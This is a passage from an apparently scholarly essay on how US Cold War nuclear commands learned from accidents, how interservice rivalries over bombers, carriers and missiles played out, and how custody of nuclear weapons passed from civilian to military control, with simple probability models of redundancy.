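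Long-range missiles met similar resistance. As late as 1956, General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The missile received adequate funding only after a civilian-led committee recommended making it a national priority and civilian officials threatened to set up a separate agency to oversee it. The historian Edmund Beard concluded that the United States could have built such missiles considerably earlier. LeMay had some reason for caution, since intercontinental missiles did not yet exist and the Air Force already had working bombers. It is also unclear how much of the resistance came from habit and how much from self-interest, because bomber pilots ran the Air Force and had both reasons to prefer bombers.

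### What Strategic Air Command learned from accidents and false warnings

Nobody had fought a nuclear war, as Enthoven reminded the general, so the planners had to rely on calculation. The writer Fred Kaplan, whom Nye quotes, thought the method began as a way to get a handle on the weapons and over the years "became a catechism". Calculation could mislead even experienced statesmen. In 1979 Henry Kissinger predicted that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviet Union take far greater risks, but Nye thinks the opposite happened.

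The forces did have real experience of accidents and false warnings, which make a better test of learning than doctrine does. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis:

- **Vandenberg Air Force Base, California.** The Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the base's ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific on a test it had scheduled earlier. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.
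- **The Tampa warning.** On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a training tape that simulated such an attack. The officers discovered this only when no explosion followed.

Sagan found that learning from these incidents and the one at Malmstrom was "minimal". In each case people either did not report the danger to higher authorities or did not recognise it. The commands did not change the relevant procedures, and they repeated many of the same dangerous operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973.

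The bombers over Thule show how little an agency could learn even from an accident that nobody could hide. The United States had built a radar station there to warn of Soviet missiles. The air defence command installed sensors that could detect a nuclear explosion, so that it could tell whether a break in communications meant a technical fault or an attack. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead. The bomber belonged to the force that stayed airborne in case of war, so it carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed and one of them had exploded, the sensors would have appeared to confirm a Soviet attack. Sagan says nobody at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters imagined this. After several B-52 crashes, civilians cancelled the airborne alert in 1968, but the command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

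The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 had more effect, though perhaps less than it seems. A repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Hours later the missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. The explosion killed David Livingston, one of two mechanics who had gone in to stop the leak. The Air Force said that nobody had ordered him to switch on the fan that set off the explosion, but the other mechanic, Jeff Kennedy, disputed this. In a review in The American Scholar, Sagan credits Damascus and other incidents with several improvements, including explosives that are harder to set off by accident and devices that stop a dropped or burning warhead from detonating. However, the devices had entered the stockpile in 1976 and the explosives in 1979, so Damascus could only have hastened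 their spread.

Even well-established precautions can lapse. In August 2007 Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Everyone assumed that someone else had checked, and for more than 24 hours the parked bomber lacked the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Such problems were not unique to the United States. In a working paper on the Soviet arsenal, Podvig (2025) considers accidents and false alarms inevitable in a system that kept thousands of warheads ready to use at short notice.

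### Crises teach leaders first

Nye describes learning as "often lumpy and discontinuous". Large organisations often learn from a crisis because it gives people with different experiences one vivid event to refer to. The Cuban missile crisis had this effect on Kennedy and Khrushchev. Within a year, Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University, and the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But eleven years after the crisis, American commands were still repeating practices that had nearly gone wrong during it.

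National leaders and military commands probably drew different lessons from the Cuban missile crisis largely because they knew different things. Kennedy and Khrushchev had experienced the danger personally, and each could change policy from the top. The people who knew about the rigged missiles at Malmstrom had strong reasons to keep quiet about them. To the commands, the crisis could also look like a success, because the forces had gone on alert and the Soviet Union had backed down. The hotline outlasted both leaders because later officials inherited it as a permanent arrangement.

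Agencies do not always learn well from crises. Levitt and March note that people overestimate the likelihood of events that have happened, especially recent and striking ones, and assume that big effects must have big causes. After a crisis, an agency may therefore prepare for a repeat of it and neglect a more likely emergency. The Pentagon's cyber incidents between 1997 and 2008 forced attention somewhat as a crisis does.

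Outside pressure can sometimes make an agency change, as a crisis can. In 1989 Bob Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer who had argued for safer warheads since the early 1970s, got half an hour with John Glenn, a senator and former astronaut who happened to be visiting the laboratory. Glenn raised warhead safety with the energy secretary. The Washington Post published a series of articles on the subject in 1990, and that June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one of the missiles that most worried the engineers off alert.

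### Were the nuclear organisations reliable after all?

Other scholars, among them Todd La Porte, argue that some organisations can manage dangerous technology with very few serious accidents by building in backups, learning by trial and error, and training their members in a strict culture of reliability. The nuclear forces look like a good example. During the airborne alert of late 1962, American B-52s flew some 20 million miles without a reported accident. No American weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident, and nobody has launched one without authority. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz similarly argues that every nuclear state has so far controlled its weapons, even when they were crude and its relations with its enemies were at their worst, because every state has a strong incentive to do so.

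In the conclusion of *The Limits of Safety* (reproduced in Milan 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*), Sagan writes that the nuclear commands did worse than people had known but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. Political leaders had asked them always to be ready to strike, even after a devastating attack, and never to have a serious accident. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Sagan blames the failures on the limits of organisations, not on incompetence.

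The disagreement is partly about how to count a near miss. To scholars who emphasise reliability, a false warning that officers see through in time may be evidence that the checks work. Sagan treats it as a failure contained by luck or an individual's good sense. The same event can therefore lower one estimate of the risk and raise another, and the absence of a catastrophe does not settle which is right. If the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would still have been 64%. At 5% a year it would have been 10%. The clean record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it is too weak to separate a small risk from a tiny one.

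The reliability argument is weakest on learning. These organisations are supposed to stay safe partly through trial and error, which cannot work if people do not report the errors. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel they have learned from results that their actions did little to produce. An organisation that always succeeds will credit whatever it happened to be doing. The Strategic Air Command's main measure of success was the absence of nuclear war, which many different procedures might have produced.

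### When slow learners help

Uneven learning is not always a defect. March showed this in 1991 with a computer simulation in which people and an organisation learn from each other. The simulated world has 30 features, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of 50 people holds a belief about every feature, recorded as 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation's official beliefs, which March calls the code, start at 0 for every feature.

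In each round the influence runs both ways. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p₁. The code in turn learns from those people whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. On any feature where most of this better-informed group disagree with the code, the chance that it stays unchanged is:

(1 − p₂)ᵏ

Here p₂ is the code's rate of learning, and k is the number of group members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has a 12.5% chance of staying the same. Nobody in the model observes the world directly, so all improvement comes from people and the code copying each other.

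March ran each version 80 times. Everyone eventually shared the same beliefs, some of them wrong, and then nothing changed. When people adopted the code quickly, they agreed sooner but learned less, because they gave up their own correct beliefs before the code could learn from them. A fast-learning code and slow-learning people produced by far the best results.

March then mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow learners (p₁ = 0.1). The mixed group ended up better informed than a group in which everyone learned at the same average speed. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed most of the gain, but the fast learners received most of the benefit. Individuals therefore have no obvious personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation benefits when some do.

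Two features of March's model limit the comparison between its 50 people and government agencies, and between its code and government policy. First, the code can always identify whose beliefs are more accurate, whereas governments have no such measure and may listen to the most powerful agency instead. The physicist Harold Brode argued for years that planners could predict fire damage, but in 1992 the targeting staff still decided to leave it out. Second, slow learners in the model are slow to accept the official view, not slow to hear about incidents, so the office that waits 14 years for enough evidence adds no useful diversity. March's result supports letting agencies disagree for a while about what the evidence means, but it gives no reason to keep the evidence from any of them.

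The simulation also suggests that newcomers can help an organisation keep adapting. When March gave each feature of the world a 2% chance of flipping in every round, the code at first grew more accurate. Then, as everyone came to agree, it stopped adapting, and its accuracy fell to the level of chance. The code stayed moderately accurate when each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in each round. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where the code was wrong. The benefit is much smaller if recruits already think like the organisation. Armed forces often move officers between posts, but an officer who arrives from another unit of the same service has probably learned much the same doctrine.

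## How armed services compete for a new weapon, and whether the rivalry helps

Separate services are more likely to disagree than units of the same service, and when a new weapon appears they usually disagree about who should own it. Typically, a service claims the mission, then builds a prototype or writes a doctrine that makes the claim look practical. Its officers look for allies in Congress, industry and the press. Eventually the defense secretary or the president decides, and the losing service either accepts the decision or finds a way around it.

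Armed services compete for a new weapon mainly because it brings money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revolt of the Admirals* (1988), by an Air Force historian, calls the job of attacking an enemy's homeland with atomic bombs "the key to the prime share of the defense budget". Services also compete to protect their autonomy. The Air Force had been part of the Army until September 1947, and having its own mission helped to justify its independence. The Navy feared losing its aircraft to the new service, and the Marine Corps feared that the Army would make it redundant. Status was also at stake. General James Doolittle told a Senate committee that the Navy was no longer the country's first line of defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Battle of the B-36* (1996), by the same historian.

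### The carrier and the bomber

The Navy and the airmen drew different lessons from the Second World War. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, naval officers concluded from the Pacific campaigns that the fleet needed its own aircraft and that carriers should be able to strike targets on land. The airmen concluded that strategic bombing had won the war. When studies found that the bombing had achieved less than the airmen claimed, they blamed the diversion of bombers to help the Army and Navy. The National Security Act of 1947 put the services under one secretary of defense but did not settle which service would do what.

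James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, tried to settle the services' roles with their chiefs at Key West, Florida, on 11–14 March 1948. They gave strategic bombing to the Air Force. The Navy kept its aircraft and could develop the weapons it needed, but not a strategic air force. *The Key West Agreement* explains that each service also received secondary, or "collateral", functions supporting the others. At a second meeting that August in Newport, Rhode Island, the chiefs agreed that naval forces would supplement the Air Force's bombing in wartime.

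This wording left room for the Navy's most ambitious project, a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier called the *United States*, which could launch planes large enough to carry atomic bombs. The Navy considered the ship one of the weapons it needed, but the Air Force saw it as the start of a second strategic air force. In May 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, told Congress that the chiefs had agreed to the carrier. Two weeks later General Carl Spaatz, who had recently led the Air Force, denied that his service had agreed to this. The chiefs voted again on 26 May, and all but the Air Force's chief approved the carrier.

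In January 1949 President Truman held the next year's defense budget to $14 billion, split almost equally among the services. This left the Air Force with 48 groups of aircraft when it wanted 70. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, compared the arrangement to throwing meat to lions and letting them fight over it. The Navy put the cost of the carrier at $190 million. According to the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, the 39 other ships in its task force would have brought the total to $1.265 billion.

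Louis Johnson replaced Forrestal on 28 March 1949 and asked the chiefs about the carrier again. This time the Army sided with the Air Force. On 23 April, five days after the Navy laid the ship's keel, Johnson cancelled it with Truman's approval. He had not consulted the Navy secretary, John Sullivan, who resigned in protest.

Naval officers responded by attacking the Air Force's new long-range bomber, the B-36. A Navy office called OP-23, under Captain Arleigh Burke, had been collecting evidence against it. Cedric Worth, a civilian assistant in the Navy Department, wrote an anonymous document alleging that Johnson and Symington had bought the B-36 because of corrupt ties to its manufacturer, Convair. One of Burke's officers helped him, as did Glenn Martin, an aircraft maker whose bombers had lost out to the B-36. James Van Zandt, a congressman who had served in the Navy, repeated the charges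 in the House of Representatives and demanded an investigation.

The House Armed Services Committee held hearings in August and found no evidence of corruption. Worth admitted that he had written the document and withdrew its allegations. In October the committee turned to strategy, and witnesses for each side presented their evidence as favorably as they could. Symington testified that the B-36 made up only 2.9% of the aircraft the Air Force was buying between 1949 and 1951, though it accounted for 16.3% of the cost. Commander Eugene Tatom, who worked on naval aviation weapons, claimed that a person in ordinary clothes could stand at one end of a runway at Washington's National Airport while an atomic bomb exploded at the other and escape serious injury.

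Denfeld testified last for the Navy and defended the carrier, against the wishes of Johnson and the new Navy secretary, Francis Matthews. On 27 October Matthews removed him with Truman's approval. The committee sided with the Air Force on the corruption charges but was closer to the Navy on procedure. According to *Louis A. Johnson*, a biography from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the committee criticised Johnson's "summary manner" of cancelling the ship, condemned Denfeld's removal as a reprisal for his testimony, and doubted that Army and Air Force generals were qualified to judge what ships the Navy needed.

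The quarrel continued after the ruling and the hearings. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, did more to settle it. The armed forces doubled in size and their budgets tripled, so there was enough money for both bombers and carriers. Carrier aircraft also provided most of the support for ground troops early in the war.

### Thor and Jupiter

The services' agreements on missiles were even vaguer than those on aircraft. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, allowed the Army missiles that would "supplement or extend the capabilities" of artillery. In 1954 they limited these missiles to "tactical targets" within "the zone of Army combat operations". The Chiefs defined none of these terms. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux 2021), a thesis by an Army major, shows how far the Army stretched them. The Army decided it needed missiles with ranges of up to 750 miles,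 more than 30 times the range of the cannon they were supposed to supplement. Deveraux blames the vagueness on the committee's need for wording that every service would sign.

In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of a Soviet surprise attack. The panel gave priority to intercontinental missiles but thought the United States could have a shorter-range missile sooner. The range of that missile was later set at 1,500 miles. The Army had no plan that called for such a weapon, but Wernher von Braun's team of Army rocket engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama offered to build one. The Air Force suggested splitting the team among the services, but Wilbur Brucker, the Army secretary, refused.

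Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson approved two missiles in November 1955. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter, mainly for ships but also as a land-based alternative to Thor. President Eisenhower approved the plan on 21 December "with some qualms", telling Wilson that he expected the services to keep arguing.

Each service assumed that the first to produce a working missile would have the better claim to operate it. In April 1956 Eisenhower asked General Maxwell Taylor, the head of the Army, what use the Army had for a missile that flew 1,500 miles. Taylor admitted that the Army "had no clear proposals for using it at this time" but asked the president not to shut it out, because he expected missiles to replace aircraft in supporting ground troops. Eisenhower replied that he disliked one service duplicating another's function simply because it did not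 trust the other to perform it.

In August the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to limit the Army to missiles with a range of 200 miles. The chiefs could not agree and sent Wilson four separate opinions. That November Wilson adopted the 200-mile limit and gave the Air Force "sole responsibility" for operating land-based missiles of intermediate range.

This ruling was clear, but it did not stop the duplication. The Army went on developing Jupiter, which it was no longer allowed to use. It also appealed to Eisenhower for a missile with a range of 500 miles, and in October 1957 the president and Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, let it go ahead. A committee comparing Thor and Jupiter had missed its September deadline for choosing between them. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October, the United States put both missiles into service, Thor in Britain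 and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey. The Army had designed Jupiter to move by road so that it would be harder to destroy, but the Air Force put it on fixed launch pads in the open.

### Polaris

The Navy had never liked Jupiter, which was too long for a ship and used liquid fuel that was dangerous to store at sea. In April 1956 Wilson allowed the Navy to study solid fuel. Lighter warheads were also making smaller missiles possible, and at the end of the year the Navy left the joint project to build its own missile, Polaris, for submarines. Burke, who had run OP-23 as a captain, was by then head of the Navy. The first submarine armed with Polaris, the *George Washington*, went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles.

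Polaris gave the Navy back most of what it had lost in 1949. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* describes how the Navy sought a role in nuclear deterrence after the Second World War and found one by putting missiles on submarines. The Key West agreement had barred the Navy from having a strategic air force, but its drafters had not anticipated submarines that could do the same work.

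The Navy's nuclear doctrine changed as its weapons changed. In the 1949 hearings its witnesses argued against immediate atomic attacks on Soviet cities, partly because such attacks would not harm military targets. The first Polaris missiles were accurate enough only for large targets such as cities, and by the late 1950s Burke was arguing that a modest force of them could deter a war if the Soviet Union could not destroy it first. Burke's argument may have been right, and there were good reasons to prefer missiles that could survive an attack, but in both cases the Navy's view of nuclear war favoured the forces it hoped to build. The Air Force wanted control over Polaris's targets, and the dispute contributed to the joint war plan of 1960.

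### Duplication as insurance

Paying two services to do the same job may waste money, but it may also protect political leaders against random failures in individual agencies (Ting 2002, *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*). The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for redundancy in 1969, and Jonathan Bendor developed it in 1985.

If each of n independent teams has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

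1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If two teams each have an independent 40% chance of building a working weapon, both will fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the leader has a 64% chance of getting one. A third such team would raise this to 78%.

If each team has a probability p of success, adding a second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds by p(1 − p). That is 24 percentage points when p is 40% but only 9 points when p is 90%. The gain is largest when p is 50%, so a back-up helps most when the first project's success is most uncertain. Kistiakowsky reasoned similarly in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, written after the missile tests had begun to go well. The government had started Thor and Jupiter as back-ups to each other because it was unsure that either would succeed, and he thought this justification had weakened once there was high confidence in both.

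The formula also assumes that the teams fail independently. Suppose that half the time they share a blind spot and so succeed or fail together. The chance of success is then 40% in those cases and 64% in the rest, or 52% overall, so the second team adds 12 points instead of 24. Thor and Jupiter used closely related liquid-fuel engines from the same company, Rocketdyne, so a basic flaw in the engine could have delayed both. Polaris used solid fuel, which made it a better hedge against that kind of failure. Calculations can share a flaw too, and two services that both measure bomb damage by blast will both miss the damage from fire.

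A leader can have a back-up weapon without setting services against each other. The Air Force was developing an intercontinental missile, Atlas, whose thin, inflated fuselage worried some engineers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*, a record of Eisenhower's National Security Council, traces a second missile, Titan, to a decision to develop a back-up for every Atlas component. According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), supporters of a second missile also hoped that competition would stimulate the contractors. Critics complained that Titan duplicated Atlas, but the Air Force owned both, so there was no fight between services over the mission.

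Duplication also often arises without anyone planning it as insurance. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces much of it to Congress, which divides authority among many committees with their own programmes.

For accidents, the formula means that adding services raises the leader's risk. If each service that holds nuclear weapons has an independent 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the annual risk of at least one accident is 1% with one service and almost 3% with three. CSET reports that the Cold War rivalries wasted time and money and introduced new dangers in command and control. The armed B-52 that circled over Thule to double-check the air defence command's sensors was an example of redundancy that added danger.

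### When agencies choose how hard to work

Landau treats each team's chance of success as fixed, but agencies can choose how much effort to make. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies will handle a task, and agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort and may not share the leader's aims. Duplication can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

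A simpler model than Ting's shows how both results can occur. Suppose that an agency chooses its chance of success, p, and that the effort costs it p²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The agency gains r if somebody completes the task, no matter who. An agency that cares a lot about the task has a high r. Working alone, it chooses p to maximise:

rp − p²/2

The best choice is p = r. Now the leader gives the same task to a second, identical agency, whose chance of success is q. The first agency's effort now matters only when the second fails, so it reduces its own chance to r(1 − q). The second reasons in the same way, and both end up at:

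p = r / (1 + r)

The table shows the leader's overall chance of getting the task done. In the last column, the agencies compete for r. An agency gets r only if it succeeds, and the two split it if both succeed.

| How much each agency values the task (r) | One agency | Two agencies, benefit shared | Two agencies, winner rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
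| 0.8 | 80% | 69% | 82% |

When the agencies share the benefit, adding a second one helps only if r is below about 0.62. Above that, the first agency was already doing nearly what the leader wanted, and the second mainly gives it a reason to do less. Even at r = 0.4, where a second agency helps, the chance of success is 49%, well below the 64% that the fixed-effort formula predicts. Making the agencies compete for the reward restores much of the effort, but at r = 0.8 the leader pays for two agencies and gains only two percentage points.

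The developers of Thor and Jupiter were clearly competing for a reward, and neither left the work to the other. Shirking is a greater danger with jobs that no service wants. Ting cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that the Navy has historically neglected moving troops and supplies by sea, and the Air Force has neglected moving them by air. If the Pentagon gave such a job to two services, each would have good reason to wait for the other.

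Another result of Ting's 2003 model is that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency. The civilian officials' threat to put the Air Force's intercontinental missile under a separate agency worked in much this way, and probably cost less than a second missile programme in another service would have.

### What the rivalries produced

The Navy's Polaris submarine missile is the best evidence that rivalry can help. *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) compares it with a later Navy submarine missile, Trident II. The Navy developed both when national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons. In the 1950s the two services were competing intensely, and the Navy offered Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's bombers and missiles. The Air Force then made its own forces harder to destroy.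 By the time of Trident II, the services were used to cooperating. The Navy presented its missile as a complement to the land-based force, and the Air Force's weapons became no safer. Cote concludes that civilian leaders can use competition to produce new doctrine.

The comparison is useful because the military problem was similar in both periods. But two cases cannot rule out other explanations, and Cote describes the link in the second case as somewhat weaker. Polaris also had able managers. Harvey Sapolsky, who supervised Cote's thesis, gave much of the credit in his 1972 history of the programme to their skill at winning support and protecting the project from interference. Without them, rivalry might have produced another missile like Jupiter.

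The strongest evidence that the rivalry does harm is the contest between the Air Force's Thor missile and the Army's Jupiter. In November 1955 the Pentagon expected to spend $358 million on intermediate-range missiles over the following two budget years. By 1957 nearly half of the Army's research budget was going to missiles and nuclear weapons, while new vehicles received 4.5% and artillery 4.3%. Other services' budgets were also strained, and Burke complained about cuts to sonar research. The rivalry also damaged relations between the Army and the Air Force, which had to fight together. In 1959 the Army's leadership commissioned a study of how it might take over the Air Force's job of supporting troops from the air. Deveraux concludes that the Army never showed why it needed Jupiter, a judgment that is more persuasive because it comes from an Army officer.

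The programmes were fast. Time's *defense retreat from pessimism* reported that Thor was on a production line while it was still in testing. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* described a flight on 19 December 1957 in which the tenth test missile travelled about 1,200 nautical miles and landed within about three nautical miles of its target. It is difficult to tell how much of this speed came from rivalry, since Eisenhower had also given the missiles the highest priority. The programmes produced two similar weapons, both slow to fuel and exposed to attack, which the United States withdrew from Europe in 1963.

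Michael Armacost, whose book on Thor and Jupiter Deveraux quotes, considered parallel projects defensible when a military problem was urgent and the technical obstacles were serious. He mainly faulted Wilson, because a defense secretary who was more confident about strategy could have made the choice clearer. Even *The Great Missile Hoax*, a June 1957 article in the Air Force-allied Air & Space Forces Magazine, agreed that competition made sense in a risky and important field. But it argued that the government should drop one of two similar projects once neither offered any particular advantage. The magazine had an obvious favourite, but the rule is sensible and consistent with Kistiakowsky's view.

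The contrast with Polaris suggests that rivalry is most useful when the rivals try different things. Jupiter was another land-based liquid-fuel missile, whereas Polaris changed the fuel, the launch platform and the way the force would survive an attack. An article from the Atlantic Council makes a similar case for "dissimilar competition" between the services. A leader who wants this benefit would do better to give the services a common problem, such as surviving a surprise attack, than to let them race to build the same weapon.

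Rivalry can also give civilians information they would not otherwise get. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* summarises an argument by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell that conflict is most constructive when agencies bring different expertise and information to a decision. The 1949 hearings made officers defend their plans for nuclear war in public, and Burke's rivalry with the Air Force gave him reason to point out in 1960 that its planners were ignoring fire damage. But rivalry also produced Worth's document and Tatom's claim about the runway, so civilians need a way to check what rivals tell them. In 1949 the committee recommended leaving judgment of the B-36's merits to the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which worked for all the services.

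Rulings on roles and missions are not permanent either. In 2019 the United States left the treaty that had banned land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles, and the Army began planning new ones. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, called the Army's plans "encroachment on roles and missions". The Army's Brigadier General John Rafferty replied that the services were competing with the country's adversaries, not with each other. In March 2021 General Timothy Ray, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and intercontinental missiles, called the Army's plan "stupid".

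## Civilian control of nuclear weapons in law and in practice

In the late 1940s, the Air Force and the Navy fought over which of them would deliver atomic bombs, but the bombs belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Over the next twenty years, presidents transferred the weapons to the armed forces in stages. Each transfer was legal, but civilian officials often knew little about how commanders meant to use them.

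### The settlement of 1946

The Army had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war Congress had to decide who would take it over. The May-Johnson bill would have allowed serving officers to sit on a part-time governing board and to fill the two top posts beneath it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), many scientists expected military control to bring more arbitrary decisions by officers who showed little interest in understanding their work. Other opponents doubted that the armed forces would respond to the public, because of their authoritarian training.

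Congress rejected the bill and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians in charge of developing, manufacturing and storing atomic weapons. The Act created a Military Liaison Committee to represent the armed forces in dealings with the Commission, and it required a military officer to head the Commission's weapons division. It also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress to oversee the programme. The president could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so he could transfer them to military custody without a new law.

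Even the president knew little about the arsenal at first. Truman was shocked when officials briefed him on the stockpile on 3 April 1947. Their written report left the number of bombs blank, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him aloud that there were about 13. None of them was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

### The argument over custody

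From 1946 the armed forces repeatedly asked for physical custody of the bombs, but not for the authority to decide when to use them. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the joint military organisation for atomic weapons, made their case at a meeting in New Mexico in May 1948. He argued that the weapons had to be available in an emergency and under a single command, and that the people who would use them in battle needed experience of handling, assembling and repairing them. After the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin a month later, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States.

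Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed the transfer on technical grounds. The bombs were complicated and needed regular inspection and testing, which he did not think the military could do. The skilled people who did this work also learned how to improve the bombs. Lilienthal's objection was mainly political. He thought that the bomb was unlike any other weapon because using it would have wide international consequences, and that the law had deliberately put it under civilians who answered to the president.

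Truman sided with the Commission in July 1948. He told Forrestal, the defense secretary, that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. The services' rivalry also counted against them. Truman's budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that giving the bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman had attributed the decision to politics and offered to reconsider it after the presidential election that November.

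### How the bombs changed hands

The technical objection lost its force within two years, because the Commission had too few staff to look after the bombs and relied on the armed forces to do it. The Military Liaison Committee had listed six custody duties: accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and for research. By 1950 military staff were guarding, inspecting and maintaining the weapons at the storage sites under the Commission's supervision. At one site, Baker, the Commission had 11 people and the armed forces about 500.

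The early bombs could be transferred in parts because each had a capsule of nuclear material that crews kept separate until they needed it. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman allowed the Air Force to store the non-nuclear parts in Britain and on Guam, and the Navy to carry some on an aircraft carrier. The Commission kept the capsules in the United States.

In April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs to the military, and they went to Guam that June. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had found out about the military's request indirectly, and Truman had already approved it by the time he invited Dean to the White House. By then at least one commissioner thought the Commission's custody was "an empty concept". In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule under which the Pentagon would have custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as it needed for readiness,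 but only the president could authorise their use.

Eisenhower went much further, allowing the military in June 1953 to keep capsules alongside the other parts on Guam and aboard carriers. In December 1954 he approved storing weapons at operational bases in the United States. In August 1955 he decided that the Commission should keep custody of only the largest weapons, those of more than 600 kilotons (40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb), including those on military bases.

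The Commission therefore sent a few custodians to each base. They depended largely on the military's networks to communicate with their headquarters, and in an emergency a senior commander could have the weapons loaded onto bombers without it counting as a transfer of custody. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the Commission in April 1956 that the arrangement served no real purpose. He had an interest in saying so, but the custodians probably could not have stopped a commander who ignored them. The Pentagon gained full custody of all weapons at military sites in 1959, and of the rest of the stockpile in 1966–67.

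The number of nuclear weapons in each organisation's hands changed as follows:

| Year | Atomic Energy Commission | Armed forces | Armed forces' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The military's case for readiness became stronger over this period. In 1948 Forrestal admitted that the armed forces would need four months to prepare for custody. By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so a delay of minutes could matter. The Commission estimated that an order to release its weapons would reach the storage sites 12 minutes after the president acted. The deputy defense secretary, Roger Kyes, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, since in an emergency officials would have to reach many people at scattered sites.

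Lilienthal's political objection applied regardless of who could maintain a bomb. The 1952 rule addressed it by leaving the decision to use the weapons to the president, whoever stored them. That would keep civilians in control only if the president knew what the commanders would do before and after the order.

### LeMay and the policy of striking first

Truman had said that he would use the bomb if he had to, but he refused to define the circumstances in advance. In September 1948 the National Security Council told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and left the decision to the president. It deliberately gave no further guidance, so the officers who planned for nuclear war had to work out most of the details.

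The Commission could not check the military's work. In 1949 the military asked for many more bombs, and Lilienthal thought the numbers arbitrary. But he had no evidence of his own about targets or war plans, and Louis Johnson, the new defense secretary, seemed unwilling to let the Commission or the State Department into military planning. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test that August, the military won the argument over production.

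The most important planner was LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command from 1948 to 1957. According to *LeMay and the "Airpower Battle"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, no American military commander had served as long in one post for nearly a century. In 1957 Eisenhower asked the Gaither Committee, a group of outside experts, to study how the country could survive a nuclear attack. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped lead the committee, recalled that it visited LeMay's headquarters in Omaha to find out how vulnerable the bombers were (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986*).

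The committee concluded that the bombers were very vulnerable and could not retaliate if the only warning came once an attack was under way. Sprague told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had spent 15 minutes explaining this to Eisenhower in front of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officials. Nobody commented or asked a question, and Sprague began to sweat, because he was telling the president that national policy could not work.

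LeMay was not worried, because he did not intend to wait for an attack. According to Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear strategy, which Nye cites, LeMay told Sprague that if he saw the Soviet Union massing its planes, he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy," and said he was going to do it.

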